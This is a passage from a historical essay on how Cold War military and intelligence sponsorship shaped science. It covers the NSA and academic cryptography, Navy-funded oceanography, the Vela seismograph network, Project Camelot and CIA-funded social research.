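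This secrecy led many people to suspect that IBM and the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables. The NSA had in fact strengthened the tables and weakened the key, which Kahn reported in 1979 was a bureaucratic compromise between the agency's own codemakers and codebreakers. Corrigan-Gibbs, drawing on a declassified NSA history, adds that the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Yet in 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". The academic critics were right about the key but wrong about the tables, and they had no reliable way to check either suspicion.

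### The length of the secret lead

| Result | In secret | In the open | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Just under 4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir; Murphy, 1990 | About 16 years |

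These delays are the times until outsiders found the result for themselves. The secret side took much longer to admit it had been first, up to 27 years in Ellis's case.

Academic researchers probably rediscovered public-key cryptography more quickly than differential cryptanalysis because it solved a problem that businesses could already foresee. To find differential cryptanalysis, researchers needed experience in breaking modern ciphers, which the open field had to build from almost nothing. IBM's design rules would also have given them a strong hint if IBM had published them.

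Four cases are too few for an average, and the sample is biased because it includes only results that the secret side later disclosed. If the agencies still hold techniques that nobody outside has found, their true lead is longer than it appears in the table. The table also leaves out anything that universities discovered first.

### The NSA tries to control the field

The NSA first tried to control the field through funding. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, writes that in 1975 the agency claimed that only it could fund research on codes, and that NSF grants for it were illegal. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for this claim. In 1977 the NSF agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals, but said it would not accept unexplained objections.

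In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute that its journals and an upcoming conference might violate arms export rules. The rules treated cipher equipment as a munition and counted telling foreigners about the technology as an export, even at a meeting inside the United States. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Inman said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

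Hellman planned to present work with Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, at the conference in October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought this was legal but warned Hellman that if they lost every appeal, "we can't go to jail for you", according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. He advised Hellman to give the talks himself, because a long court case could ruin a new PhD. The students wanted to take the risk until they spoke to their families. They stood silently on the stage while Hellman read their papers.

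MIT temporarily stopped mailing out its RSA report. The government prosecuted nobody. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers wrote in an internal memo that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private-sector scientists from disclosing their own ideas on cryptography. The memo was not binding, so researchers still could not be sure they were safe from prosecution.

In the spring of 1978, the Patent Office placed a secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device, six months after his university applied for a patent. The order was issued under a 1951 law that continued wartime patent secrecy, and Wallerstein notes that the office gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. It issued a similar order to inventors in Seattle who hoped to sell a telephone scrambler for about $100. Both orders caused an uproar. The office lifted Davida's in June and the scrambler order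 in October.

The NSA's director argued that Davida's patent application suggested he wanted to profit, and that a secrecy order would never have come up if he had published in a journal instead. Kahn replied that this avoided the question of whether the invention could do any harm. The director's argument also shows how weak the government's position was, because a secrecy order could silence an inventor who applied for a patent but not one who sent the same idea to a journal.

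Inman considered a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer military restrictions on business and research, and his bill made no progress.

In July and August 1980 he wrote to the NSF about grant proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. In December the NSF approved Adleman's grant, which included the sixty-day review clause.

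Rivest's grant took longer. MIT objected that the clause was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF agreed on different wording and awarded the grant in September 1981. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), it took a White House-level decision to settle that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography.

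The NSA may have been especially wary of Rivest because of its own earlier mistake. Corrigan-Gibbs found that the agency had reviewed and approved the NSF grant that paid for RSA. In its internal history, the agency complains that the proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat".

### The voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at Inman's request. The NSF paid for it. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer.

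The NSA told the group that it had three main worries about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency couldn't break, they might notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already had, and someone might publish a method that endangered American codes. New codes had to last a long time, some until 2030. Boak gave his colleagues much the same reasons in private and thought that damage to American codes was the less likely danger. This suggests the agency was fairly honest about its motives.

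But it may have exaggerated how easily other countries would react. Kahn pointed out that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. In 1960 two NSA defectors named countries whose codes the agency could read, and several of those countries changed nothing.

The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, authors and journals could ignore the advice.

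Hellman voted for the plan, but Davida, another member, dissented and opposed any restraint. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. For instance, mathematicians studying how hard certain problems are to solve might produce results that others could easily turn into a cipher. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

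By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It had security concerns about two of them, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency was still uneasy about the system because journals considered papers while the agency was reviewing them, so a major breakthrough might appear in print before it could respond.

Pierce declared in 1984 that the system had failed, quoting a description of it as "all but officially ignored". This seems too harsh for the first years. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the system had existed for two years at most, so authors must have sent in roughly a quarter of their papers or more. But many of these may have come from MIT, which was sending its papers anyway. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the system was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that research had suffered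 no apparent long-term chill. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" after about a decade because cryptography had gained so many uses. The Council and Inman could both be right if the system remained officially available after most authors had stopped using it.

Davida's main fear, that the voluntary system would become compulsory, did not come true. But the low number of disputes doesn't prove that review was harmless, because some researchers may have avoided sensitive topics. Pierce mentions one scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA control.

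Wallerstein doubted that the same approach would work easily in other sciences. Cryptography in 1982 had only a few dozen researchers, and most of them worked together. The NSA used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge a paper quickly. Few papers raised problems. In most fields an agency would face far more papers and understand them less well. Cryptography soon outgrew these conditions, which is probably the main reason the system faded.

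### Why the field grew anyway

Boak told his colleagues that the government paid for most serious academic work on codes, through the NSF, the Office of Naval Research and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In theory, the NSA could use these agencies to cut off the field's funding. But the officials who ran the programs mostly came from universities, believed in open research and were reluctant to help. The NSA did get the Office of Naval Research to promise to consult it about future grants. Since agencies often don't have to explain a rejection, we can't tell how many cryptographers lost funding as a result. The NSA also began its own small program of grants for unclassified cryptography in 1982, five years before it began giving grants for mathematics in general.

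Research on codes was also cheap. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) emphasize the microprocessor, which made powerful computers inexpensive from 1971 on. A cryptographer who lost a sponsor could keep working with a desk and a modest computer, while a physicist might lose an accelerator. Walling and colleagues counted dozens of open papers in five years and more than two dozen companies selling encryption equipment.

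Those companies were responding to a real need. American banks moved about $400 billion a day by computer in the early 1980s, and they worried about fraud. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. But demand grew more slowly than the NSA had expected. Boak saw no rush to buy in 1981, and Inman later said that for years there was supply but no demand outside governments. He thought this was why the NSA lost less foreign intelligence to the new ciphers than he had feared. Commercial need therefore better explains why scientists and companies took up the subject than how much they sold.

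The NSA's lack of legal power was probably the most important reason. If Congress had passed a law like the Atomic Energy Act, Hellman's lawyer could not have told him to go ahead, and MIT might never have resumed its mailings. Without such a law, the agency could only ask people to cooperate or threaten them with export rules that the government's own lawyers considered unconstitutional. Boak admitted that the agency's leverage was "rather limited", because the public saw no danger in codes comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Newspapers also sided with the professors.

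Even a strict American law would have covered only part of the field. Biham and Shamir were working at the Weizmann Institute in Israel when they rediscovered differential cryptanalysis.

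## Oceanography and seismology: fields built with military money

Oceanographers needed ships, and seismologists who wanted to study the whole Earth needed instruments on several continents, so unlike cryptographers in the late 1970s, they could not easily work without a sponsor. The Navy paid for most of the growth of American deep-sea oceanography after the Second World War, and the Defense Department paid for much of the growth of seismology from 1959. Researchers in both fields learned far more than they could have without this money, but historians disagree about what oceanography lost in return.

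### Why submarine warfare needed oceanography

Before World War II, according to Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021), no American made a living by studying the ocean beyond coastal waters. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had a scientific staff of eleven and paid for its first expedition, in 1940, with a $10,000 grant from the Geological Society of America. Woods Hole, its counterpart in Massachusetts, had no year-round staff.

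Submarines gave the Navy a reason to pay for more oceanography. Ships find submarines with sonar, by listening for them or sending out a pulse of sound and timing the echo. Sound travels more slowly in colder water and bends toward it, so its path depends on how the temperature changes with depth. In much of the ocean, warm surface water lies above a thermocline, a layer where the temperature falls quickly with depth. A sonar beam that enters the thermocline bends downward, which can leave a region beyond it that little sound reaches. A captain who knew the water temperatures could estimate the range of his sonar or where to hide from another vessel's sonar.

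The seafloor mattered to the U.S. Navy because it reflects sound, and undersea mountains block sound. During the Cold War, the Navy built a global system of underwater microphones to track Soviet submarines and put nuclear missiles on its own submarines. In a description of its oceanographic program, the Navy counted the abyssal depths as part of its operating area and called even the sediments and rock beneath the seafloor important.

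At Woods Hole, Maurice Ewing and Joe Worzel developed a wartime echo sounder for the Navy that measured depth continuously. Ewing later ran the Lamont Geological Observatory at Columbia University, where the military paid for long research voyages. The Navy helped set up a laboratory for underwater sound at Scripps and paid for *Alvin*, a small submarine that Woods Hole operated. Oreskes lists several Navy offices besides the Office of Naval Research that paid for research, and some private money came from Bell Laboratories. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* (2022), a review of Oreskes's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, therefore overstates the case when it calls the Office of Naval Research the sole patron of American oceanography for several decades.

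The Navy's practical problems sometimes led to good theory. Henry Stommel of Woods Hole wondered why the ocean has a thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and the cold water below. Heat from the surface should slowly spread downward and blur this boundary, unless cold water rises from below and keeps it sharp. With the physicist Arnold Arons, Stommel developed a model in which cold water sinks in a few places near the poles, spreads through the deep ocean and rises slowly almost everywhere else. Because the Earth rotates, some of the deep water has to flow in narrow currents along the western edges of the ocean basins.

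Many oceanographers cite Stommel's model of deep circulation as pure science that the Navy happened to fund. Oreskes argues that Stommel framed the problem as he did because sonar had drawn attention to the thermocline, which others studying deep circulation had ignored. If she is right, the Navy's sponsorship changed the science and improved it.

Oceanographers worried about the Navy's influence from the start. In the late 1930s a group of conservative professors at Scripps opposed Navy funding because they thought government money would threaten their independence. They lost, but the dispute turned them against Scripps's Norwegian director, Harald Sverdrup. A few years later they accused him of being a Nazi, and the government denied him a security clearance. Many of Scripps's postwar programs would depend on classified data that he might not have been able to see, and he left both the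 country and the field. In the early 1960s some Woods Hole scientists asked the trustees to remove the director because they thought he put the Navy's needs ahead of basic research. The trustees refused, and those scientists had to leave.

### The classified depth charts

Marie Tharp, a geologist with a second degree in mathematics, joined Ewing's group in 1948 as a drafter. She soon worked for Bruce Heezen, who collected depth soundings at sea. By 1952 the group had tens of thousands of soundings from the North Atlantic. Tharp arranged them into six profiles, each a cross-section of the seafloor from one side of the ocean to the other. All six crossed a ridge in the middle. The individual mountains didn't match from one profile to the next, but a V-shaped notch at the crest did, most clearly in the three northern profiles. Tharp thought it was a rift valley, where the seafloor was splitting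 apart.

Heezen dismissed this as "girl talk", according to *Marie Tharp's Adventures in Mapping the Seafloor, In Her Own Words* (Tharp, 2020). The valley looked too much like continental drift, a theory almost all American geologists rejected. He changed his mind in 1953, after Bell Laboratories asked him where to lay telephone cables. For that project, his assistant Howard Foster was plotting earthquakes at the same scale as Tharp's maps. When they laid one map over the other on a light table, the earthquakes lined up inside the valley. They could then use earthquakes to trace the valley where no ship had taken soundings.

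Such data are usually published as contour maps, whose lines join points of equal depth. But the Navy classified detailed contour maps of the ocean floor, presumably because a submarine could use one to work out its position from its own soundings. *Extending modern cartography to the ocean depths* (Doel, Levin and Marker, 2006) describes new depth charts as "born classified". Heezen and Tharp instead published a physiographic diagram, a drawing of the terrain as it might look from a low-flying plane. It showed the ridge, the valley and the plains on either side, but not exact depths.

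Tharp called secrecy an "ulterior motive", since she and Heezen also liked how the drawings contrasted smooth plains with rugged mountains. The Library of Congress (2025) gives a second practical reason, which is that drawing let them fill the gaps in their data between the ships' tracks with likely terrain. Tharp admitted that this meant making educated guesses.

The Navy's rule therefore didn't suppress the discovery. It did mean that other scientists couldn't check the drawing against the depths or calculate anything from it, a serious loss when parts of a map are guesswork. But the drawings also reached many people who would never have studied a contour map, and Tharp thought they helped make continental drift respectable. The Navy paid for some of the later mapping. After Ewing fell out with Heezen and fired Tharp, she worked at home, paid from Heezen's Navy grants. She and Heezen used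 soundings from two Soviet ships for their 1964 map of the Indian Ocean.

Oreskes argues that Navy secrecy delayed plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist, tried through his Navy contacts to get important seafloor data declassified, but failed. In 1966 the president of the American Geophysical Union complained that earth scientists were drawing large conclusions from limited data, although ships and instruments were collecting more than ever. Oreskes concedes that nobody can prove an advance would have come sooner without the secrecy, but her evidence shows that leading scientists thought it was holding them back.

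Tharp's account suggests that disbelief held them back at least as much. Heezen had the soundings and still rejected continental drift. According to Doel and colleagues, he hoped the map would support a rival theory that the Earth was expanding. Ewing fiercely opposed drift, and his feud with Heezen, which had nothing to do with the Navy, later kept Heezen and Tharp away from Lamont's data for years. A German expedition in the 1920s had taken soundings that would have revealed the ridge in the South Atlantic, but nobody analyzed them for decades. Heezen also shared the main finding openly. In 1957 he took a globe showing the rift system to Princeton, where Hess told him he had shaken the foundations of geology. Hess later developed the theory of seafloor spreading, in which new crust forms at the ridges and moves outward.

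### Detecting underground nuclear tests

Seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth, became important to the military because of arms control. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted to detect violations, and underground tests were the hardest to detect because their signals resemble those of small earthquakes. When experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer, they had seismic records of only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons, but they agreed that a monitoring system was feasible.

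Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), describes how this agreement collapsed after the United States set off more underground explosions and analyzed the records. The two sides fitted different formulas to the same tests, with *M* for the seismic magnitude and *Y* for the explosion's yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

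The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but for smaller explosions the American one predicts a weaker signal. At one kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, it gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the other formula gives 4.2. This gap matters because a monitoring system would have had to distinguish a secret test from earthquakes, and weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

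The Soviets had got their formula by excluding the smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes. They wanted a treaty and found that monitoring would be easy, while the American delegation kept finding difficulties. But not all the Americans argued for the policy they preferred. Hans Bethe supported a ban, yet he defended a theory that a bomb exploded in a large cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, which would make a ban harder to enforce. Barth's evidence shows how much politics could influence scientists' conclusions when the data were poor. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

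American seismologists were badly equipped to settle the argument. According to a National Academies history, the field before this period was "relatively primitive" and depended on a handful of dedicated workers, usually with minimal resources. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments, so records from different stations were hard to compare.

In 1959 Hugo Benioff and Frank Press of Caltech and Jack Oliver of Lamont served on a White House panel, so academic seismologists helped decide what the government should buy. In *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, Berkner, Benioff and colleagues urged the government to supply new instruments to seismic stations around the world within a year, even if the United States had to do it alone. The panel also wanted research on the fundamental problems of detecting and identifying underground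 tests, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian*. That September the Defense Department began Project Vela, which included a part called Vela Uniform that dealt with underground explosions.

Vela spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, or about $20 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The annual figure was more than university physics departments received from the whole federal government for unclassified basic research in 1953. Much of the Vela money went into building and running large groups of instruments, so universities received only part of it.

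The yearly budget for seismic research then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975. Universities received around $6 million a year until 1983. If they received that much even when the budget was lowest, the cuts fell mostly on other parts of the program. A National Academy of Sciences report concluded that Vela Uniform had "spurred and underwritten" much of the field's growth. It also credited oil exploration, the general postwar expansion of science, and the International Geophysical Year, a cooperative program of 1957 and 1958.

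### The worldwide seismograph network

The most valuable part of Vela for science was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed the first station in New Mexico in October 1961 and 89 more by the end of 1963. The network peaked in the early 1970s at about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019). France, which was developing its own nuclear weapons, did not take part.

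Every station had an accurate clock and the same six seismographs, calibrated the same way. Three recorded fast vibrations and three recorded slow ones, with one instrument in each set for north–south, east–west and up–down motion. The stations sent their records to a data center, which copied them onto film and supplied them to anyone for a nominal fee. A graduate student with no security clearance could study an earthquake in Chile using records from several continents.

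These records helped establish plate tectonics. Seismologists locate an earthquake by comparing when its waves reach different stations. Some of the positions Foster plotted in the 1950s were uncertain by several hundred miles. The new clocks and instruments made much better maps possible, and these showed narrow belts of earthquakes along what geologists now recognize as the edges of plates.

Seismologists could also use the records to work out which way a fault had slipped. A slip pushes the ground toward some stations and pulls it away from others, so they compared the first movement at many stations. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Lamont applied this method to the faults that cut across mid-ocean ridges and offset them. If these faults had torn continuous ridges in two, their sides would slip in the direction that moved the pieces of ridge farther apart. Sykes found that they slipped in the opposite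 direction, as expected if new seafloor was spreading outward from both pieces.

The National Academies later called the network an outstanding success as a research tool and said its data had been key to testing seafloor spreading and plate tectonics. Barth wrote in a later history of the discipline that the network's importance for research could hardly be overestimated.

But the network was vulnerable because it had one main sponsor. The Pentagon stopped paying for it in fiscal 1967, Congress failed to agree on a plan for the Commerce Department to take over, and routine maintenance stopped. The US Geological Survey took charge in 1973 and ran the network with less money until 1996. University research later had similar trouble as the Pentagon concentrated on building working monitoring systems. In 1990 Congress moved some of the money into a program for universities, but its funding was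 so unstable that many leading seismologists chose not to take part, according to the National Research Council.

### What oceanographers did not study

Oreskes argues that the Navy left oceanographers with large areas of ignorance as well as knowledge. In her view, they came to see the ocean as the Navy did, as a medium for sound and machines, and neglected it as a home for living things. She describes projects that failed to get support because they didn't fit the Navy's mission. These projects are good evidence for her argument, because scientists wanted to do the work and the Navy's priorities stopped it.

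Her best-known example comes from the early 1990s, when oceanographers proposed to measure global warming by sending loud pulses of sound across the ocean. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so pulses that arrived earlier each year would show the ocean was warming. The oceanographers had given little thought to how the noise might affect whales, and when biologists objected, they had no convincing evidence to offer. Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to their weak ties with marine biologists, after decades in which the Navy had encouraged them to concentrate on physics. Another review, BSPS's *Science on a Mission*, adds that the neglect of marine biology discouraged research on the damage the Navy's own technology could do. This is a more serious charge, because the Navy had little reason to want that damage studied.

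The whale dispute shows that these oceanographers knew too little biology, but they might have known just as little without the Navy. American deep-sea research barely existed before the war, so another sponsor would have had to pay for the ships, and physicists who study sound might have ignored whales under any sponsor.

The history of the submarine *Alvin* also complicates the argument. Oreskes found that the Navy wanted it for salvage and for work on a submarine-listening system, though scientists usually describe it as a vessel for basic research. When it was being planned, few scientists at Woods Hole could think of much use for it, and it spent its first three years on military missions. Yet one of the great discoveries in ocean biology depended on this Navy-built submarine. Researchers in *Alvin* found animals living around hot springs on the deep seafloor, in communities that get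 their energy from chemicals instead of sunlight. Oreskes replies that military demands still largely set *Alvin*'s schedule and that other worthwhile projects lost out.

Doel, Hamblin and Barth pay more attention to what the fields gained and to the scientists' own part in it. Doel and colleagues accept that military money made the Lamont voyages possible and that secrecy affected the style of the map. But they found that the map also depended heavily on Bell Laboratories, whose support earlier historians had overlooked. Heezen evidently could use several sponsors and data sources to get around the limits of any one of them. But this study covers only one project, and Heezen was unusually resourceful.

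Jacob Hamblin's *Oceanographers and the Cold War* (2005) calls oceanography "unsurpassed in its interconnections with the American military-industrial complex", but it also describes extensive international cooperation, including exchanges of data with the Soviet Union. So scientists with a military sponsor could still work across the Cold War divide, though this cooperation is weaker evidence about subjects the Navy considered sensitive, where exchange was least likely. The strongest evidence that scientists influenced their sponsor comes from seismology, where Press, Oliver and Benioff sat on the panel that recommended the new instruments. They could influence the government because it needed much the same equipment as they did.

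Oreskes agrees that the Cold War was a golden age for knowledge of the oceans, so she and the other historians disagree mainly about how to weigh the costs. In the similar dispute over distortion in physics, she thinks each side was right about its own claims but wrong to reject the other's. She also has good reason to distrust oceanographers' recollections that they were completely free. They used to joke about painting their proposals blue, which meant making basic science look useful to the Navy. She argues that with *Alvin* they did the reverse, presenting military work as basic science because they didn't like to think of themselves as serving the state.

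### Open data, open grants and shared questions

The military paid for the depth soundings and the seismograph network, both of which were important for plate tectonics. Anyone could get the seismograms, but the detailed depth charts were restricted, and scientists without access to them had to rely on a drawing. The Navy had more reason for secrecy because a precise chart might help an enemy submarine, while a record of an earthquake gave little away. The seismograph network also needed other countries to host its stations, and they would probably have been less willing to do so for a secret American program.

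Secrecy affected who could take part in the research. Vela's unclassified grants went to universities whose students could use the network's records and publish what they found. At Scripps, where much of the work would depend on classified data, a false accusation was enough to end Sverdrup's career in the United States.

The choice of subjects depended mostly on whether the sponsor and the scientists wanted to answer the same question. The Pentagon needed to know what earthquakes look like and how their waves pass through the Earth so that it could tell them from explosions, and seismologists already wanted to know this. The Navy and Stommel both had reason to care about the thermocline. But this kind of support could end once the sponsor had its answer, and oceanographers had to look for new backers when Navy funding began to decline in the 1970s, according to Science News' *A new book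 explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*.

Open data would have solved only part of oceanography's problem. If the Navy had released every depth chart in 1952, Hess and others could have tested their ideas about the seafloor sooner, but marine biologists would still have needed a sponsor interested in different questions to fund research on whales.

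## Social science: Project Camelot and hidden sponsorship

In the 1950s and 1960s, American military and intelligence agencies also paid for research on foreign societies and human behavior. Many social scientists, unlike oceanographers and seismologists, need people to answer their questions, and people may refuse if they think a researcher works for an army or a spy agency. Exposure of this sponsorship therefore hurt even scholars who had taken no government money.

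### The plan for Project Camelot

American University in Washington ran the Special Operations Research Office (SORO) for the Army. In 1964 SORO started planning Project Camelot, a study of the causes of revolution. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) puts its budget at $4 million to $6 million over three to four years, which would have made it the largest American social science project since the war.

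The Army expected to help governments in developing countries resist communist revolts. It wanted an early warning system, along with tested advice on how to prevent violence. SORO planned to work in four steps:

1. Build a model, from existing research, of the features of a society that lead to revolution. The political scientist Harry Eckstein supplied the main idea, a distinction between preconditions, such as deep social divisions, and the precipitants that set off the violence.
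2. Test the model on 21 internal wars since 1940, from Argentina in 1943 to Turkey in 1960.
3. Study five countries that seemed close to revolution. The first list was Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela.
4. Use a study of one country as a final test of the model's predictions.

The second step had a serious weakness. All 21 cases were internal wars, so on their own they could not show which conditions distinguish countries that have revolutions from those that don't. The planners admitted that prediction might prove impossible and called the project a feasibility study.

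SORO hired Rex Hopper, a sociologist at Brooklyn College, to direct Camelot. He spent a sabbatical at SORO and then gave up his professorship, so the project took at least one teacher from a university. Many of the staff hoped to make American policy less violent. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist on the project, said it rested on the belief that people could achieve the goals of revolutions peacefully. The Army's internal task statement, however, was about planning advisory and assistance operations abroad.

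Camelot was unclassified. *Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints a description of the project that SORO sent in December 1964 to scholars who might attend a four-week planning conference the next summer.

### Exposure and cancellation

Chile was not on SORO's list. But Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was going there in spring 1965 and arranged with SORO to ask about possible research. He told Chilean scholars that the National Science Foundation was paying for Camelot and that some famous American sociologists had joined. Both claims were false, and Rohde could not establish why he lied.

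Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, knew the Army was the sponsor because Hopper had invited him to take part. *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966) quotes from his refusal. Galtung thought the plan leaned toward American military intervention and treated Latin Americans as objects of study, though he did not object to the Army's money as such. He later added that the project's high salaries could upset the local market for social scientists.

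Galtung told his Chilean colleagues, and one of them confronted Nutini at a lunch on April 23. The academics kept the matter mostly to themselves for over a month. Eventually Raúl Urzúa, who ran the sociology school at the Catholic University, gave the full plan to the editor of the Communist newspaper *El Siglo*, which began printing it in mid-June. Chile's Chamber of Deputies opened an investigation. The American ambassador, who had learned of Camelot from the Chilean press, sent angry cables to Washington. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled the project on July 8, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to begin and before SORO had collected any data.

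Rohde thinks Camelot was canceled mainly because of a turf war between the Pentagon and the State Department. The Pentagon was spending over $20 million on social research in 1965, while the State Department's research bureau had $125,000. State officials resented the military's growing role in foreign policy, and one of them almost certainly leaked the story to the American press. But they also had reasonable worries about the research itself. Weeks earlier, they had persuaded the Army to drop a study of French-Canadian separatists from Camelot because Canada would have seen it as interference.

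### Review and secrecy after Camelot

In August 1965 President Johnson told the State Department to make sure government-sponsored social research on foreign policy was proper. The department set up a Foreign Affairs Research Council to review projects that involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or other sensitive activities. The council's reviews covered research for the military, the CIA and the foreign affairs agencies but exempted grants to universities. Its reviewers considered whether a project might embarrass the United States. They had neither the training nor the authority to judge whether it was good social science.

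The council refused only six of the 284 studies it reviewed in its first two years. In the first year it attached extra conditions to 40 percent of studies, typically a higher level of classification or closer coordination with American officials abroad. Classification made diplomatic sense because foreigners were less likely to hear about a secret study, but it also made the research harder for other scholars to examine.

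The Pentagon reacted similarly, ordering its research offices to classify any document that implied American involvement in another country's internal conflicts. The offices could publish individual studies but were not supposed to reveal their connection to the overall purpose. The day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new assignment that amounted to breaking Camelot into small, apparently unrelated projects. The Senate cut $1.1 million from a military appropriation in response to the affair, according to UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds*. The Pentagon still had $27 million for foreign area research in fiscal 1968.

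### The cost to uninvolved scholars

Camelot was still causing trouble for unconnected researchers in May 1966, when Diuguid, a *Washington Post* reporter on leave, wrote from Santiago. Mario Planet, head of the University of Chile's journalism school, had canceled an opinion survey because early checks suggested people would not cooperate. Pollsters who went ahead were getting many more refusals, especially from educated people. Such uneven refusals can bias a survey even if it reaches enough people overall.

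Americans also found it harder to talk to Chilean Communists and Socialists. Kalman Silvert, an American scholar who had publicly criticized Camelot, needed the archdiocese to write to the parents of 5,000 students to save his study of education. Dale Johnson, another American, was studying Chilean industrialists when the Chamber of Deputies denounced his work as espionage.

But Chile never imposed formal limits on foreign research, and American academics kept coming. The ambassador said the consequences were milder than he had expected. In an August 1965 poll in Chile, only 16 percent had heard of Camelot, but they were the best educated, and all of them condemned it. Diuguid relied largely on interviews, so he could not measure how much research Chile lost. The refusals and canceled surveys still show a loss of access, much of it for Chilean scholars.

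### CIA money at MIT

Concealment was part of the arrangement at MIT, unlike in Camelot, where the sponsor was open and one consultant hid it. MIT founded its Center for International Studies in 1951 as a direct result of the Cold War, according to the center's *History*. Its longtime director, the economist Max Millikan, had just spent a year as an assistant director of the CIA. He wanted the center's scholars to help policymakers and advance the social sciences.

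American Foreign Relations' *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory* explains that Millikan used government money passed through the CIA for studies of the communist world, while the Ford Foundation and others paid for work on developing countries. The sponsors therefore influenced which parts of the world Millikan's center studied, but they did not necessarily control each scholar's work. While at the center, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote a book on Indonesian farming, and he recalled that Millikan had no intellectual input into it.

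The secrecy also affected people who relied on the center's research. The center wrote a study of foreign aid for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. One senator still thought the study was good, but he later complained in the Congressional Record that the committee had not known the center began with a grant from the CIA, an agency with a stake in foreign policy.

The center gave up CIA money in 1966, and a Ford grant replaced some of it. By then the center was getting much more from other government agencies, mainly in the Defense Department.

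### The Human Ecology Fund

Many of the scholars whom the CIA paid through the Human Ecology Fund did not know they were working for the agency. The CIA set up this foundation in 1955, under a different name, and used it until 1965. It was part of MK-Ultra, a CIA program that looked for ways to control human behavior and make prisoners talk. According to an internal CIA report from 1963, grants through such foundations hid the agency's interest and let researchers publish their findings, except for any military implications.

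The psychologist Martin Orne tested how easily Boston-area college students could be hypnotized. He said in 1978 that his project had unwittingly received about $30,000 through the fund, according to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Grants Funded Hypnosis Research*. Muzafer Sherif got $8,500 for research on youth gangs, and CIA staff later used his findings to think about how to handle Soviet defectors. Other grants, such as one for a new study of the suburb of Levittown, had no obvious intelligence use and probably just made the fund look like an ordinary foundation.

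Sidney Gottlieb, the CIA chemist in charge of MK-Ultra, said the usual method was to find someone already working on a subject that interested the agency and encourage him to continue. The Pentagon chose among professors' proposals at Stanford in a similar way, but those professors could at least find out who was paying and decide whether to accept. Nobody can say how much the fund changed psychology, partly because the CIA destroyed most of the MK-Ultra records in 1973.

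Newspapers began exposing the CIA's secret funding on a large scale in 1967. They eventually named more than 225 institutions that had received CIA money directly or indirectly, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review, and suspicion spread to almost every private organization that worked abroad. According to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Financial Links*, Harvard found that it had received $456,000 between 1960 and 1966 from foundations that passed on CIA money.

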